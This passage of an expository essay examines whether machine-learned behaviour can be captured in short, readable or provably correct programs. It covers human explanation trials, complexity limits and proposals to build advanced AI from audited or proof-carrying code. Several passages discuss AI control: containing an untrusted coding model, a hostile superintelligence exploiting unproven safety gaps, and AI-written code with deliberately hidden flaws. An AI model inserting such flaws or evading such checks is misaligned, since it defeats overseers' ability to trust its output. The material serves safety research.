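A correct learned program can still leave people worse off than the examples alone would. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, using the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond to the lines of the original game.

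An ILP system learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its rules use "pairs", meaning two of a player's marks on a line whose last place is empty:

- *One move:* complete a line.
- *Two moves:* make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- *Three moves:* make exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and choose it so that you can then win in two moves.

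Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then took a second test of 15. During training, everyone learned which moves were right. Half also saw text and pictures based on the machine-learned rules. The main analysis covered 58 people, recruited online, whose first scores were close to average.

The explanations helped people find two-move wins (p = 0.028) but had no clear effect on one-move wins. Scores for three-move wins fell among people who received explanations (p = 0.005). Explanations had no consistent effect in three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, perhaps because many participants already played well.

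### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", which sets two conditions for a useful explanation.

The first condition limits how much a person has to learn. They treat a learner as someone searching through possible programs. If there are p basic operations and m templates for rules, and each rule has at most j conditions, the number of programs with n rules is about

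mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

The Island Game analysis uses two operations, four templates and at most two conditions, so each extra rule multiplies the number of programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are about a thousand programs with two rules, a million with four, and 34 billion with seven. Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that people recruited online could learn about two rules and students about four. The three-move strategy needs seven, and the researchers suggest that people made mistakes because they learned only part of it.

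The second condition concerns the work of running the program in one's head. Ai and colleagues estimate this by adding up the symbols a person has to keep track of at each step. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. Asking for a legal move from that board takes 12 symbols, holding the old and new boards together takes 21, and confirming the answer takes 1, so these three steps total 34. An explanation can help only if its total is lower than the total for solving the problem with the minimum knowledge, in this case the legal moves and what counts as a win.

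| Type of win | Few enough rules to learn? | Less work than without the explanation? | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | yes | no | no clear difference |
| Two moves | yes | yes | better |
| Three moves | no | yes | worse |

Counting pairs spares the player from imagining each of the opponent's replies, which saves work in a two-move win but not in a one-move win.

The window fits all three results, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on rules from the same study that the window is used to explain. The window needs to be tested on new people and tasks, with the limit fixed in advance. The idea that a reader searches through millions of programs is also an assumption, since the explanation shows the reader the right program.

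### Teaching the parts first

If a program is too long to learn at once, a teacher might start with part of it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, using merge sort, a standard way of putting a list in order. Merging combines two ordered lists by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first items. To sort 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, a computer first merges neighbours into the pairs 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3. It then merges the first two pairs into 2–4–5–6, and the result with 1–3.

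Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance to compare two at a time. Some learned merging before sorting, and others did the reverse. Half of each group also received explanations of merging based on rules that an ILP system had learned. The analysis covered 79 people, scored by how closely their final order matched the correct one.

People who learned merging before sorting were better at sorting than people who learned sorting first (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Ai and colleagues attribute this to having less left to learn. Once merging is available, the learned program for sorting has three rules instead of five, much as a function in DreamCoder's library shortens later programs. The schedule may also explain the difference, because everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned sorting first had a session on merging before being tested on sorting. The researchers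 acknowledge that such effects are hard to rule out.

The explanations did not significantly affect scores on either task. The cognitive window predicts this for merging, because the learned rules were no easier to carry out than the simplest solution.

The researchers also compared the order in which people weighed the fruit with the steps of known sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, an efficient method, rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test. This is weak evidence that the explanations taught better strategies, because the number who used merge sort also rose, from 2 to 9, in the group that learned merging first without explanations. The researchers also reported the most striking changes among the algorithms they analysed in each group.

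### Explanations written by language models

In these trials, experts wrote the templates that turned learned rules into ordinary English. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models could translate the rules instead. An ILP system learned a strategy for finding the one faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best test is the one that divides the possible faults most evenly. With eight faults to consider, a test that divides them four and four provides one bit of information, while a test that divides them one and seven provides only 0.54 bits.

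Two language models described the learned program in words, and another combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three models then rated these explanations above the experts' templates from the Island Game and sorting studies. The researchers checked the highest-rated explanations themselves and rejected some that contained errors.

The human trial's analysis covered 144 people, of whom 40 received no explanation, 62 received one from the language models, and 42 received a short one written by an expert. They trained on circuits, then chose tests for circuits, blocked water pipes and a search through an ordered list. The type of explanation made no significant difference in any of the three areas (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

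Neither the experts' explanations nor the language models' helped people overall, although the study's title attributes the failure to the language models. The experts' explanations showed an advantage only in a later, exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In this group, people who read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who read no explanation (p = 0.046) and those who read the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). Ai and colleagues point out that the experts' explanations were brief and concentrated on the main decision, while the language models' were longer. The models used, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may write better explanations. Even if another language model graded those explanations highly, that would not show that people had learned anything from them.

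### Language models as substitute readers

Human trials are slow and expensive, so researchers also use language models as test readers. In automated simulatability, a language model reads an explanation of another model, then predicts that model's output on new inputs. This seems more objective than grading explanations, because each prediction is right or wrong. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the language model can score well without using the explanation.

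Language models had to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so always predicting the correct class would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 when they were given only the task and the class names, which required matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. They could do this without any information about the classifier if the same texts were hard for both.

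Adding explanations usually raised the readers' scores only slightly. In one test, the possible professions were dentist, physician and surgeon. One explanation method linked "dentist" to terms such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another mainly treated academic terms such as "Ph.D." and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". The average score was 0.712 with either explanation. Telling the readers to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

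Researchers can try to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as `Class_0`, but an explanation can undo this by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues wrote an "explanation" that only linked `Class_0` to the word "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it scored higher than every real explanation because it let readers go back to answering the original question.

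Explanations helped more on hard tasks, such as telling annoyance from anger, so these results do not prove that language models ignore explanations. The reader models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might behave differently. Poché and colleagues recommend testing several reader models on unfamiliar tasks, including more cases the classifier gets wrong, and always comparing real explanations with a baseline that only reveals the labels.

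Poché and colleagues did not test rule lists or source code, but the same shortcut could affect tests of those too. A language model might predict most of a bank's decisions from general knowledge of lending. To check whether it had used the rules, a researcher could reverse one of them, so that having a guarantor leads to a refusal, and see whether the model's predictions change. Even a language model that passed this check would not be a reliable substitute for a person, because it could work through a program of several thousand lines, while the human trials suggest that some people struggle with seven rules.

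## Why might some tasks have no short, readable program?

If people can struggle to learn seven rules, a task can have a readable program only if some program for it is fairly short or divides into parts that a person can study separately. Most functions provably have no short program in any language. It is less clear whether this applies to the tasks people care about.

### Counting programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it in some general-purpose language. Switching languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program written in one language can run in another if an interpreter is added. But the interpreter may be longer than the program, and this limit doesn't apply to restricted languages such as decision trees. Checking whether an odd number of ten features are present takes one short expression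 in Python, `sum(x) % 2 == 1`, but a decision tree needs 1,024 leaves to do it.

A yes-or-no function of ten yes-or-no inputs has to give an answer for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. The number of programs of up to 200 bits, or about 25 characters of text, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰⁰ = 2²⁰¹ − 1.

Each program computes at most one function, so fewer than one function in 2⁸²³ has a program this short.

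Allowing mistakes doesn't change the conclusion. If a program may be wrong on up to 10% of the combinations, it is an acceptable match for fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰ functions. All the short programs together cover fewer than 2²⁰¹ × 2⁴⁸⁰ = 2⁶⁸¹ functions, less than 2⁻³⁴³ of all 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. A list of all the answers takes 1,024 bits, and even with 10% error most functions need a program of more than 540 bits.

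Real tasks differ from most of these functions, whose answers follow no pattern. Nobody could learn such a function from examples, because the answers in the training data would not help predict the others. If a network does well on new cases, the task must have some regularity.

The regularity in a task may still be too complicated for a person to follow. The size of a trained network's file limits the complexity of what the network computes, but for a network with several billion weights, that limit is very loose. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, in general. Researchers can show that a task has a short program by finding one, but if they fail, one may still exist.

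### Theorems about simplicity and error

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler program that approximates a model, and counts it as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below some limit. The central theorem is that an explanation less complex than the model must differ from it on at least one input. Otherwise, the two would be the same function and have the same complexity.

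The theorem makes more precise Rudin's remark that explanations must be wrong, but it guarantees only that an explanation gives at least one wrong answer, which could be one in a trillion. Rao also claims that the average error must be above zero, which is false if the explanation and the model differ only on inputs that never occur.

A stronger theorem concerns random yes-or-no functions. Rao's calculation supports it for programs up to about 18% as long as the full list of answers: for almost all such functions, any program that short is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 combinations, so the limit is about 189,000 bits, and a random function has no accurate program that a person could read. The theorem is stated for any program even slightly shorter than the list, which is too strong. A program could store the answers for 60% of the combinations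 and always give the more common answer for the rest. It would be about 40% shorter than the list but wrong on at most half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of the total.

Rao also studies smooth functions, whose output can change only at a limited rate. To approximate one, a program can divide the input space into a grid and store one value per cell. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, the output changes no faster than the inputs do, and the error must stay below 0.1. With two inputs, a grid of 8 × 8 = 64 cells is enough. With ten inputs, the same method takes 16¹⁰ cells, about 1.1 trillion.

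This shows that a large table is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. A function that always returns 5 is smooth, and one number describes it perfectly however many inputs it has. Rao's lower bound on the error is meant to hold for every smooth function, so this example refutes it. The size of the table also depends on how the data vary. If a thousand measurements can vary in only ten independent ways, the table grows as it would for ten inputs.

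Rao concludes from these theorems that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The argument works only if "error" means the worst error on any input, so one wrong answer counts as much as a million. A regulator who would accept an explanation that is right 99.99% of the time could still get all three for some complex models.

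Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related limit for models that assign probabilities to outputs. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate those probabilities to any precision. For an input x and its correct output y, their inequality is roughly

−log₂(probability the model gives y) + (explanation's length in bits) ≥ (complexity of y for someone who knows x).

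The first term is small when the model performs well. The inequality holds because anyone with the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities, then use a short code to specify y if its probability is high. Suppose y takes 5,000 bits to specify even when x is known, and the model gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The explanation must then be at least about 4,000 bits long.

Four thousand bits is only about 570 characters, which anyone can read. The complexity of an output is never much greater than its length, so the inequality is almost uninformative about yes-or-no decisions such as the bank's. It matters more for long outputs, such as essays and images. Suzuki and Wang conclude that for complex tasks people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter to them. They acknowledge that their theorem does not cover partly faithful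 explanations or account for how long a program takes to run.

### Short programs that nobody understands

Both papers use length because it is easier to define than readability. But a short program can be very hard to understand. This one takes a whole number n:

`while n > 1: n = 3*n + 1 if n % 2 else n // 2`

The Collatz program repeatedly halves even numbers, and triples odd numbers and adds 1, until it reaches 1. It takes 10 steps from 26 but 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 on the way. Nobody has proved or disproved the Collatz conjecture that the program stops for every starting number. ProofAtlas, a website for computer-checked mathematics, lists a September 2026 proof that at least some fixed share of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 × ln(n) steps.

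BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* describes an even smaller program called Antihydra, a machine with six states and two symbols. Its instructions fit in a 12-entry table, but determining whether it ever stops would require solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture.

A short program can also generate a long one. A fairly short script that contains the rules of chess can train a network by having it play against itself. Anyone who runs the script with the same settings gets the same network, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of the script, however many weights it has. But someone who reads the script still won't learn how the network judges a position.

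### Programs that exist but are hard to find

Even if a task has a short, clear program, finding that program may take too long. Suppose someone wants to convert a black-box model into a decision tree, knows that a small tree would match the model exactly, and can get the model's output on any input. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) proved in *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* that finding an accurate tree is NP-hard even if the tree may be larger than necessary by any fixed factor, such as a hundred.

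Their proof starts with functions for which it is already hard to tell whether the smallest tree has s leaves or slightly more, say 1% more. They combine r copies of such a function into a new one that outputs "yes" when an odd number of the copies do. The tree sizes multiply, so the gap grows from a factor of 1.01 to 1.01ʳ. With 70 copies, the larger tree is about twice the size of the smaller.

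These are worst cases, and algorithms such as GOSDT and SPLIT find good trees for many real datasets. But the best general guarantee for this problem dates from 1989 and is weak. If there are 100 features and the smallest tree has 16 leaves, the guarantee allows a tree with roughly 100⁴, or 100 million, leaves.

Analysing a program can be hard even after someone has found it. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to find the smallest explanations for decision trees, rule sets and rule lists. Most versions of the problem are NP-hard in general. The smallest change that would reverse a decision is easy to find for a tree but hard to find for a rule set or rule list, although many people find short rules easier to read. Some versions become manageable when the model has few rules or the explanation is short.

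### Questions that no computer can always answer

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm, however long it runs, can correctly decide for every program in a general-purpose language whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose, for example, that a perfect checker could tell whether a program returns the square of its input n. For any program A, we can build a new program that first runs A and then returns n². The new program returns the square only if A eventually stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether A stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

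Despite Rice's theorem, it is possible to prove things about a particular program, as Bastani and colleagues did for a Pong player. The theorem also applies only to sufficiently powerful languages. In LOOP, a small language designed for studying computation, a program must fix the number of repetitions before each loop begins, so every program stops. The table compares LOOP with some other languages. In the table, trees and rule lists test yes-or-no features, and transformers read strings of any length and store numbers with limited precision.

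| Language | Does every program stop? | Can a computer always tell if two programs behave identically? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | yes | yes, quickly |
| Rule lists | yes | yes, but slowly in the worst case |
| Transformers | yes | yes, but the memory needed can grow exponentially |
| LOOP | yes | no |
| Python | no | no |

By this measure, a transformer is easier to check than Python code, although the code is easier to read. Some tasks need much longer programs in restricted languages, or cannot be expressed in them at all. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved the result about transformers in the table. They also showed that for some small transformers, any equivalent formula in a standard logical language is exponentially larger. Pruning shrank the 16-million-line translation of a four-layer network to three lines, but it could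 not produce a short, exact formula for those transformers.

Researchers can also make verification easier by checking fewer inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) examines how a small part of a GPT-2-sized model closes quotation marks. The researchers verified this part on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts rather than verifying the model on all possible text.

### What a label proves

Even a short program that a computer can check may mislead readers if its names are wrong. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that models based on logic or probability seem readable largely because people have labelled their parts.

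Wentworth uses a well-known causal diagram as an example. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects work the next day. Replacing every label with random letters would leave the model's calculations unchanged, but a reader would no longer know what they were about. For Wentworth, interpretability means working out what the parts of a model correspond to in the world. A variable called "tree" may not track trees reliably, and checking whether it does is as hard as checking whether a neuron does.

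The bank's rule list has this weakness too. Suppose the "missed payment" column also includes payments that the bank processed late. The rules would look the same, but line 2 would refuse some people because of the bank's mistakes. An auditor could discover this by checking how staff fill in the column. A variable that an algorithm has invented is harder to check, because there may be no such procedure to examine. Invented predicates are easier to interpret if they are defined using familiar terms, as `new1` is in the grandparent program.

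Several people who replied to Wentworth accepted the point about labels but thought the title went too far. One reply compared a probability model that has 5 unlabelled numbers with a network that has 5,000 and does the same job. The smaller model is clearly easier to understand, but if one had a trillion numbers and the other a quadrillion, neither would be readable and the difference would hardly matter.

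Another reply pointed out that the designers of a probability model choose how it reasons. If researchers found that a neural network applied a standard method of reasoning to a huge table of probabilities, they would consider this great progress, even if they couldn't read the table. Someone who builds the probability model directly knows the method from the start. Wentworth partly agreed, but noted that a neural network also has a designed structure that limits which parts can affect one another.

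A third reply gave examples of large systems that are useful and fairly transparent although no one person understands them completely, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for producing images, and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. These examples are a good objection to the theorems about length, which treat a program that is too long for one person as unreadable. A programmer can use one part of Unity by learning its inputs and outputs, without reading the rest.

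But people designed those systems in parts so that other people could work on them. An algorithm that rewards only accuracy does not favour programs divided in this way. Program synthesis has produced well-structured programs for small tasks, such as recognising handwritten characters, partly because researchers chose the building blocks. A critic in the same discussion doubted that this approach would work for a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. Nobody has yet learned a program of that size from data, so the disagreement is unresolved.

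### Chess and other tasks with many small patterns

A task may also lack a short program because it depends on many small regularities, as judging a chess position does. Beginners learn to count nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. Stronger players also consider whether a side has both bishops, whether pawns shelter the king, and many other features.

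Suppose that, apart from the piece count, the value of a chess position depends on 1,000 independent features, each of which adds or subtracts 0.03 points. Together they typically shift the value by 0.03 × √1000, or about 0.95 points, which is almost a pawn. Any ten of them account for only 1% of this variation, and a program needs 900 to account for 90%, so a short program can't be accurate. If each feature instead had half the effect of the one before, the first four would account for 99.6% of the variation, and a short program could be accurate.

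Real chess probably lies between these extremes. Poesia and Sampaio's chess models soon stopped improving as training data increased, while a neural network kept improving. This plateau is consistent with many small patterns remaining to be learned, but the limits of their method could also explain it.

Chess has a short program for perfect play. It tries every possible continuation to the end of the game and chooses a move with the best guaranteed result. The program is short because the rules of chess are short, but no computer could finish running it, so practical chess programs have to evaluate positions before the game ends. Engineers can keep part of the process readable by writing the search for good moves as ordinary code and using a neural network only to evaluate the positions the search reaches.

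Some patterns useful for judging a chess position may have no explanation that a person would find satisfying. A program might give a small bonus for an odd arrangement of pawns because players who had it won slightly more often. A reader can understand the test and predict its effect on the score, but can't explain why the arrangement helps beyond saying that it works on average.

This is enough for many purposes. People follow similar advice, such as working backwards from the exit of a maze, and every series of "why" questions eventually ends with something people have simply observed. A doctor can use the seizure score 2HELPS2B without knowing why each finding predicts a seizure.

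Knowing why a pattern holds matters more when conditions change. Chess players know that two bishops are valuable because together they can reach squares of both colours and attack along open diagonals, so they value them less when pawns block those diagonals. They couldn't adjust the pawn bonus this way without knowing the reason for it. An average over many games is still a fairly safe guide in chess because the rules stay the same, but the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data was unsafe to rely on because it depended on how hospitals treated those patients.

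## Could advanced AI systems be built from readable code?

Even if a task has no short program, it might have a long one that people can read in parts. Since 2019, several researchers have proposed building advanced AI systems from such code. Neural networks could help write it, but people would use the finished program only after reading or checking it.

### Learned source code and proof-carrying code

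In *Position Paper*, Juliano (2019) proposed "transparent machine learning", in which a learning algorithm searches for source code instead of adjusting weights. Both the model and the learner would be programs that a competent engineer could read and change. Engineers could build the learner into the finished program so that the program keeps updating itself, or leave the learner out for safety.

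Juliano expected the main obstacle to be the labelling problem, which is how to make the code legible. The first learned programs would probably have functions with names such as `_EB29F654701535CC`. Better names would not be enough, because readers also need familiar algorithms, a sensible structure and comments that explain the purpose of each part. Juliano concedes that this may require general AI, meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The paper lists research directions but has no working system.

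Juliano also allows a program to come with data that is hard to interpret, such as a table of facial measurements. The code that uses the table would still be readable, but if most of what the system has learned is in the table, reading that code is not much more helpful than reading the code that runs a neural network.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, rely on proof more than on reading. They want AI systems to consist of proof-carrying code, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification (a precise statement of what the program must do). Their plan has four steps:

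1. AI discovers the necessary knowledge and algorithms.
2. People write the specification, with help from AI.
3. AI writes code to meet the specification.
4. AI proves that the code meets it.

Secure hardware would run only code that has a valid proof. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is easy, and one checker for the Metamath proof language is only 300 lines of Python. People would need to trust the checker, the hardware and the specification, but not the AI that wrote the code.

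Tegmark and Omohundro expect that these systems will generally not be neural networks. Networks are good at learning because training can improve them through many small adjustments. But Tegmark and Omohundro argue that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. Extracting that algorithm is difficult. A model could write down what it has learned, but they worry that this requires general intelligence. If so, the method would come too late to make the first general AI safe. Alternatively, a second AI could extract the algorithm from the first one's weights. Researchers have so far done this only for small networks trained on simple tasks.

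They also argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control. A theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that if a safety property has no proof, some situation consistent with the assumptions violates it. A hostile superintelligence might find that situation. But a proof protects people only if its assumptions describe the real world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" general AI is feasible and notes that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant.

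### Trusting a program without trusting its author

Also in 2023, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse suggested having an unreadable model write a readable program. People can already trust a neural network's answer if they can check it, understand the network or trust how it was trained. Skalse adds a fourth option, in which people check the program the network wrote and then use that program to produce the answers.

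Skalse uses the example of medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy, but they cannot test it on every possible question. If the model instead wrote an expert system, a program made of explicit medical rules, people might be able to verify that no input would make the program recommend homeopathy.

The general argument has four steps:

1. People can trust a program without trusting its author, just as they can trust a proof without trusting the mathematician.
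2. If people fully understood how a network does a task, their explanation would amount to a readable program for that task.
3. So if people can fully understand networks for all important tasks, readable programs exist for all of them.
4. An AI system could then write those programs.

The first step is only partly right. A computer can check a proof against an exact statement, but nobody can state exactly what counts as running a company well. People have to judge the code, and they can miss deliberate flaws in code that looks plausible. Skalse accepts that the model writing the code must be reasonably well behaved, but expects this to be easier than making an autonomous agent safe, because a model can write software without long-term goals of its own.

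The second step is sound if "fully understood" means that someone could reproduce the network's behaviour from the explanation. However, interpretability research can be useful without going that far. For example, a tool can reveal when a model recognises a test without showing how to replace the model with code. Some tasks might therefore have no readable program even if researchers learn enough about networks to make them safer.

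The third step follows from the second, but the fourth does not follow from the third. Even a small decision tree known to exist can be very hard to find. People can recognise faces without being able to write a program that does it.

One reply to Skalse gives a better reason for optimism. Writing a new program is at most as hard as fully interpreting an existing network, because a full interpretation would itself count as a new program. Writing one may be much easier, because the writer can choose a simpler method. The writer can also mix code with learned parts. For example, a language model could write 1,000 Python functions that detect features of a chess position, and a network that uses those features might be smaller than one that has to detect them itself.

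Researchers have since combined readable code with neural networks for narrower tasks, as in Mall and colleagues' programs for satellite images, but the networks remain unreadable.

### Training by editing code

In 2024 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon, of the French Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, proposed a method they call "constructability". A language model corrects a program's mistakes by proposing changes to its code instead of adjusting a network's weights. People review the changes and automatic tests check them before they are accepted.

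To improve a Go program, for instance, developers could use an existing strong program to identify the move that lost a game. One language model would explain the better move, and another would turn the explanation into code. The developers would keep the powerful coding model contained and release only the audited program. Segerie and Gédéon consider a fully autonomous general AI too dangerous even if it is transparent, so they favour many specialised systems, such as one that washes dishes and another that walks the dog.

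Their prototype had to recognise one class of flower, mostly daisies, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Claude wrote a diagram of how visible features combine, and separate software divided the photographs into segments. One small neural network learned to recognise petals and another to recognise the discs at the centre of flowers. A third network used these two to recognise flower heads with 85% accuracy.

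The full system was right 76% of the time on a test set in which half of the pictures showed the flower, so guessing would score 50%. The system had learned something useful, but it made three times as many mistakes as an ordinary network, which was right 92% of the time and was only about as large as each small network was allowed to be. The researchers also had to sort the image segments by hand because the AI models they tried were unreliable. Claude's diagram kept growing as they added pictures, and nobody could tell how the petal network recognised a petal. Today's models might do much better, but the prototype does not show that constructability can compete with deep learning.

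Segerie and Gédéon's best evidence is Stockfish, a chess program that was superhuman before it used deep learning. Between versions 1 and 10, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. By the usual rating formula, version 10 should score about 99% against version 1. Programmers proposed changes to the code, and an automatic system tested them.

This shows that people can greatly improve a program without making it much longer. But chess has exact rules and a clear result, so a computer can test a change by playing thousands of games. A change to a program that gives legal advice is harder to test. Chess programs also get much of their strength from searching through possible moves, which takes little code. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, so Stockfish is now better evidence for systems that combine code with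 neural networks than for code alone.

Segerie and Gédéon also cite Eureka, in which a language model writes reward functions for training robots. These functions stayed short as they improved, and they beat those written by experts. But only the reward function is readable. The robot's policy is still a neural network, which constructability would also replace with readable code.

### Would it be as hard as building general AI?

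Critics of Skalse's plan argued that only a general AI could write the code for another one. They also suspected that the readable version would be much harder to build. Every known example of general intelligence, including the human brain, is a large optimised system whose workings are hard to follow, and none is an expert system.

Skalse replies to the first point that the plan is meant to produce a general AI that people can trust, even if that means building an untrusted one first. That answer works only if developers can contain the first system and are willing to wait for its replacement. Segerie and Gédéon admit that such restraint seems very unstable, since each company could profit from using its powerful model directly.

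On the second point, Skalse suggests that expert systems failed mainly because they took so much work. He says that IBM's Watson, which answered quiz questions, took a large team about four years to build. AI programmers could do far more work. Segerie and Gédéon cite a forecast that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work, three times their rough estimate of all the work behind Google's code. But extra labour helps only if a readable program for the task exists and the AI programmers can find it.

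Another critic argued that stacks of rules break on unusual cases and interact in unexpected ways, and doubted that an expert system could match even a fairly small neural network at paraphrasing or judging the sentiment of a text. Skalse had no counterexample, but replied that some loss of performance is acceptable and that the program need not be a stack of rules. Later evidence supports the critic's doubts about text tasks, since RuleChef's rules did much worse than a neural network at finding personal information.

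### Who would read millions of lines?

Segerie and Gédéon estimate that the Mac operating system has 100 million lines of code. They calculate that someone who learned a concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, that would cover the whole system, but the calculation doesn't allow any time for sleep.

Suppose instead that a reviewer checks 200 lines an hour for 1,600 hours a year:

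| Program | Lines of code | Time for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish before 2020 | 14,000 | 70 hours |
| Mac operating system | 100 million | about 310 years |
| A very large learned program | 100 billion | about 310,000 years |

For programs of hundreds of billions of lines, Juliano proposes "adding one more human" until the group understands the whole program. Large software projects already work this way. But Juliano accepts that a group might be too slow to predict what a superintelligent program would do, and suggests using a series of trusted AI systems, each able to understand the next.

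Even skilled reviewers miss many flaws in code. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious security flaws in open-source code that experts had missed over decades of review. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of those it rated most serious, and 90.6% were real.

AI reviewers can therefore do much of the reading, but people remain a bottleneck. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for only 629 of those flaws (12%). An AI reviewer also has to be trustworthy if another AI may have written the code dishonestly.

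Developers can make code easier to review by restricting how it is written. One commenter on constructability recommended rules like those NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses for the C language. These forbid functions that call themselves and require a fixed limit on almost every loop, so that a tool can confirm that the loop ends. Segerie and Gédéon also want heavy testing, and cite the database program SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code.

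Being able to read a program's code doesn't guarantee that people will understand its output. Juliano thinks the most likely result of searching for superintelligent programs is a program whose code people can read but whose output is too complex, or arrives too fast, for them to follow.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so how to trust that code is already a practical question. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that people don't fully understand the programs AI agents write for them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A language model can safely make mistakes in a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again.

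Until recently, such proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. The best-known example, a small operating system core called seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C code and took experts years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem, and the project took a few weeks.

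The researchers began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes. They turned the expected results of these tests into statements about every possible input, and Claude then proved the statements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs and all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, which is too many to test. The proofs show that, for each input, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

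OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read these lines, because a small trusted program checks them. Claude produced 13 million lines in 11 days when writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). A mathematician who trusts the checker needs to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses.

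The software proofs assume a simplified model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, and they do not cover programs that run several threads at once, code loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. They also apply only to the parts of each library that the tests use. Most importantly, a program that has been proven not to crash can still give wrong answers. The bank's loan program, for example, could pass a no-crash proof even if it approved every applicant. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such faults, which break the unwritten rules of how software should work and rarely trigger automatic detectors.

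Claude also proved some stronger properties. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it meets a formal description of how Python behaves. To check that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the remaining differences, around 850, were all known special cases.

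The software that a verified program runs on can still fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib and finding a memory error in the system that runs programs written in Lean, the language used for the proof. Proofs about compiled code reduce this risk because they do not depend on the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for a complete Linux program for the x86 processors found in most PCs.

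### Checking the specification

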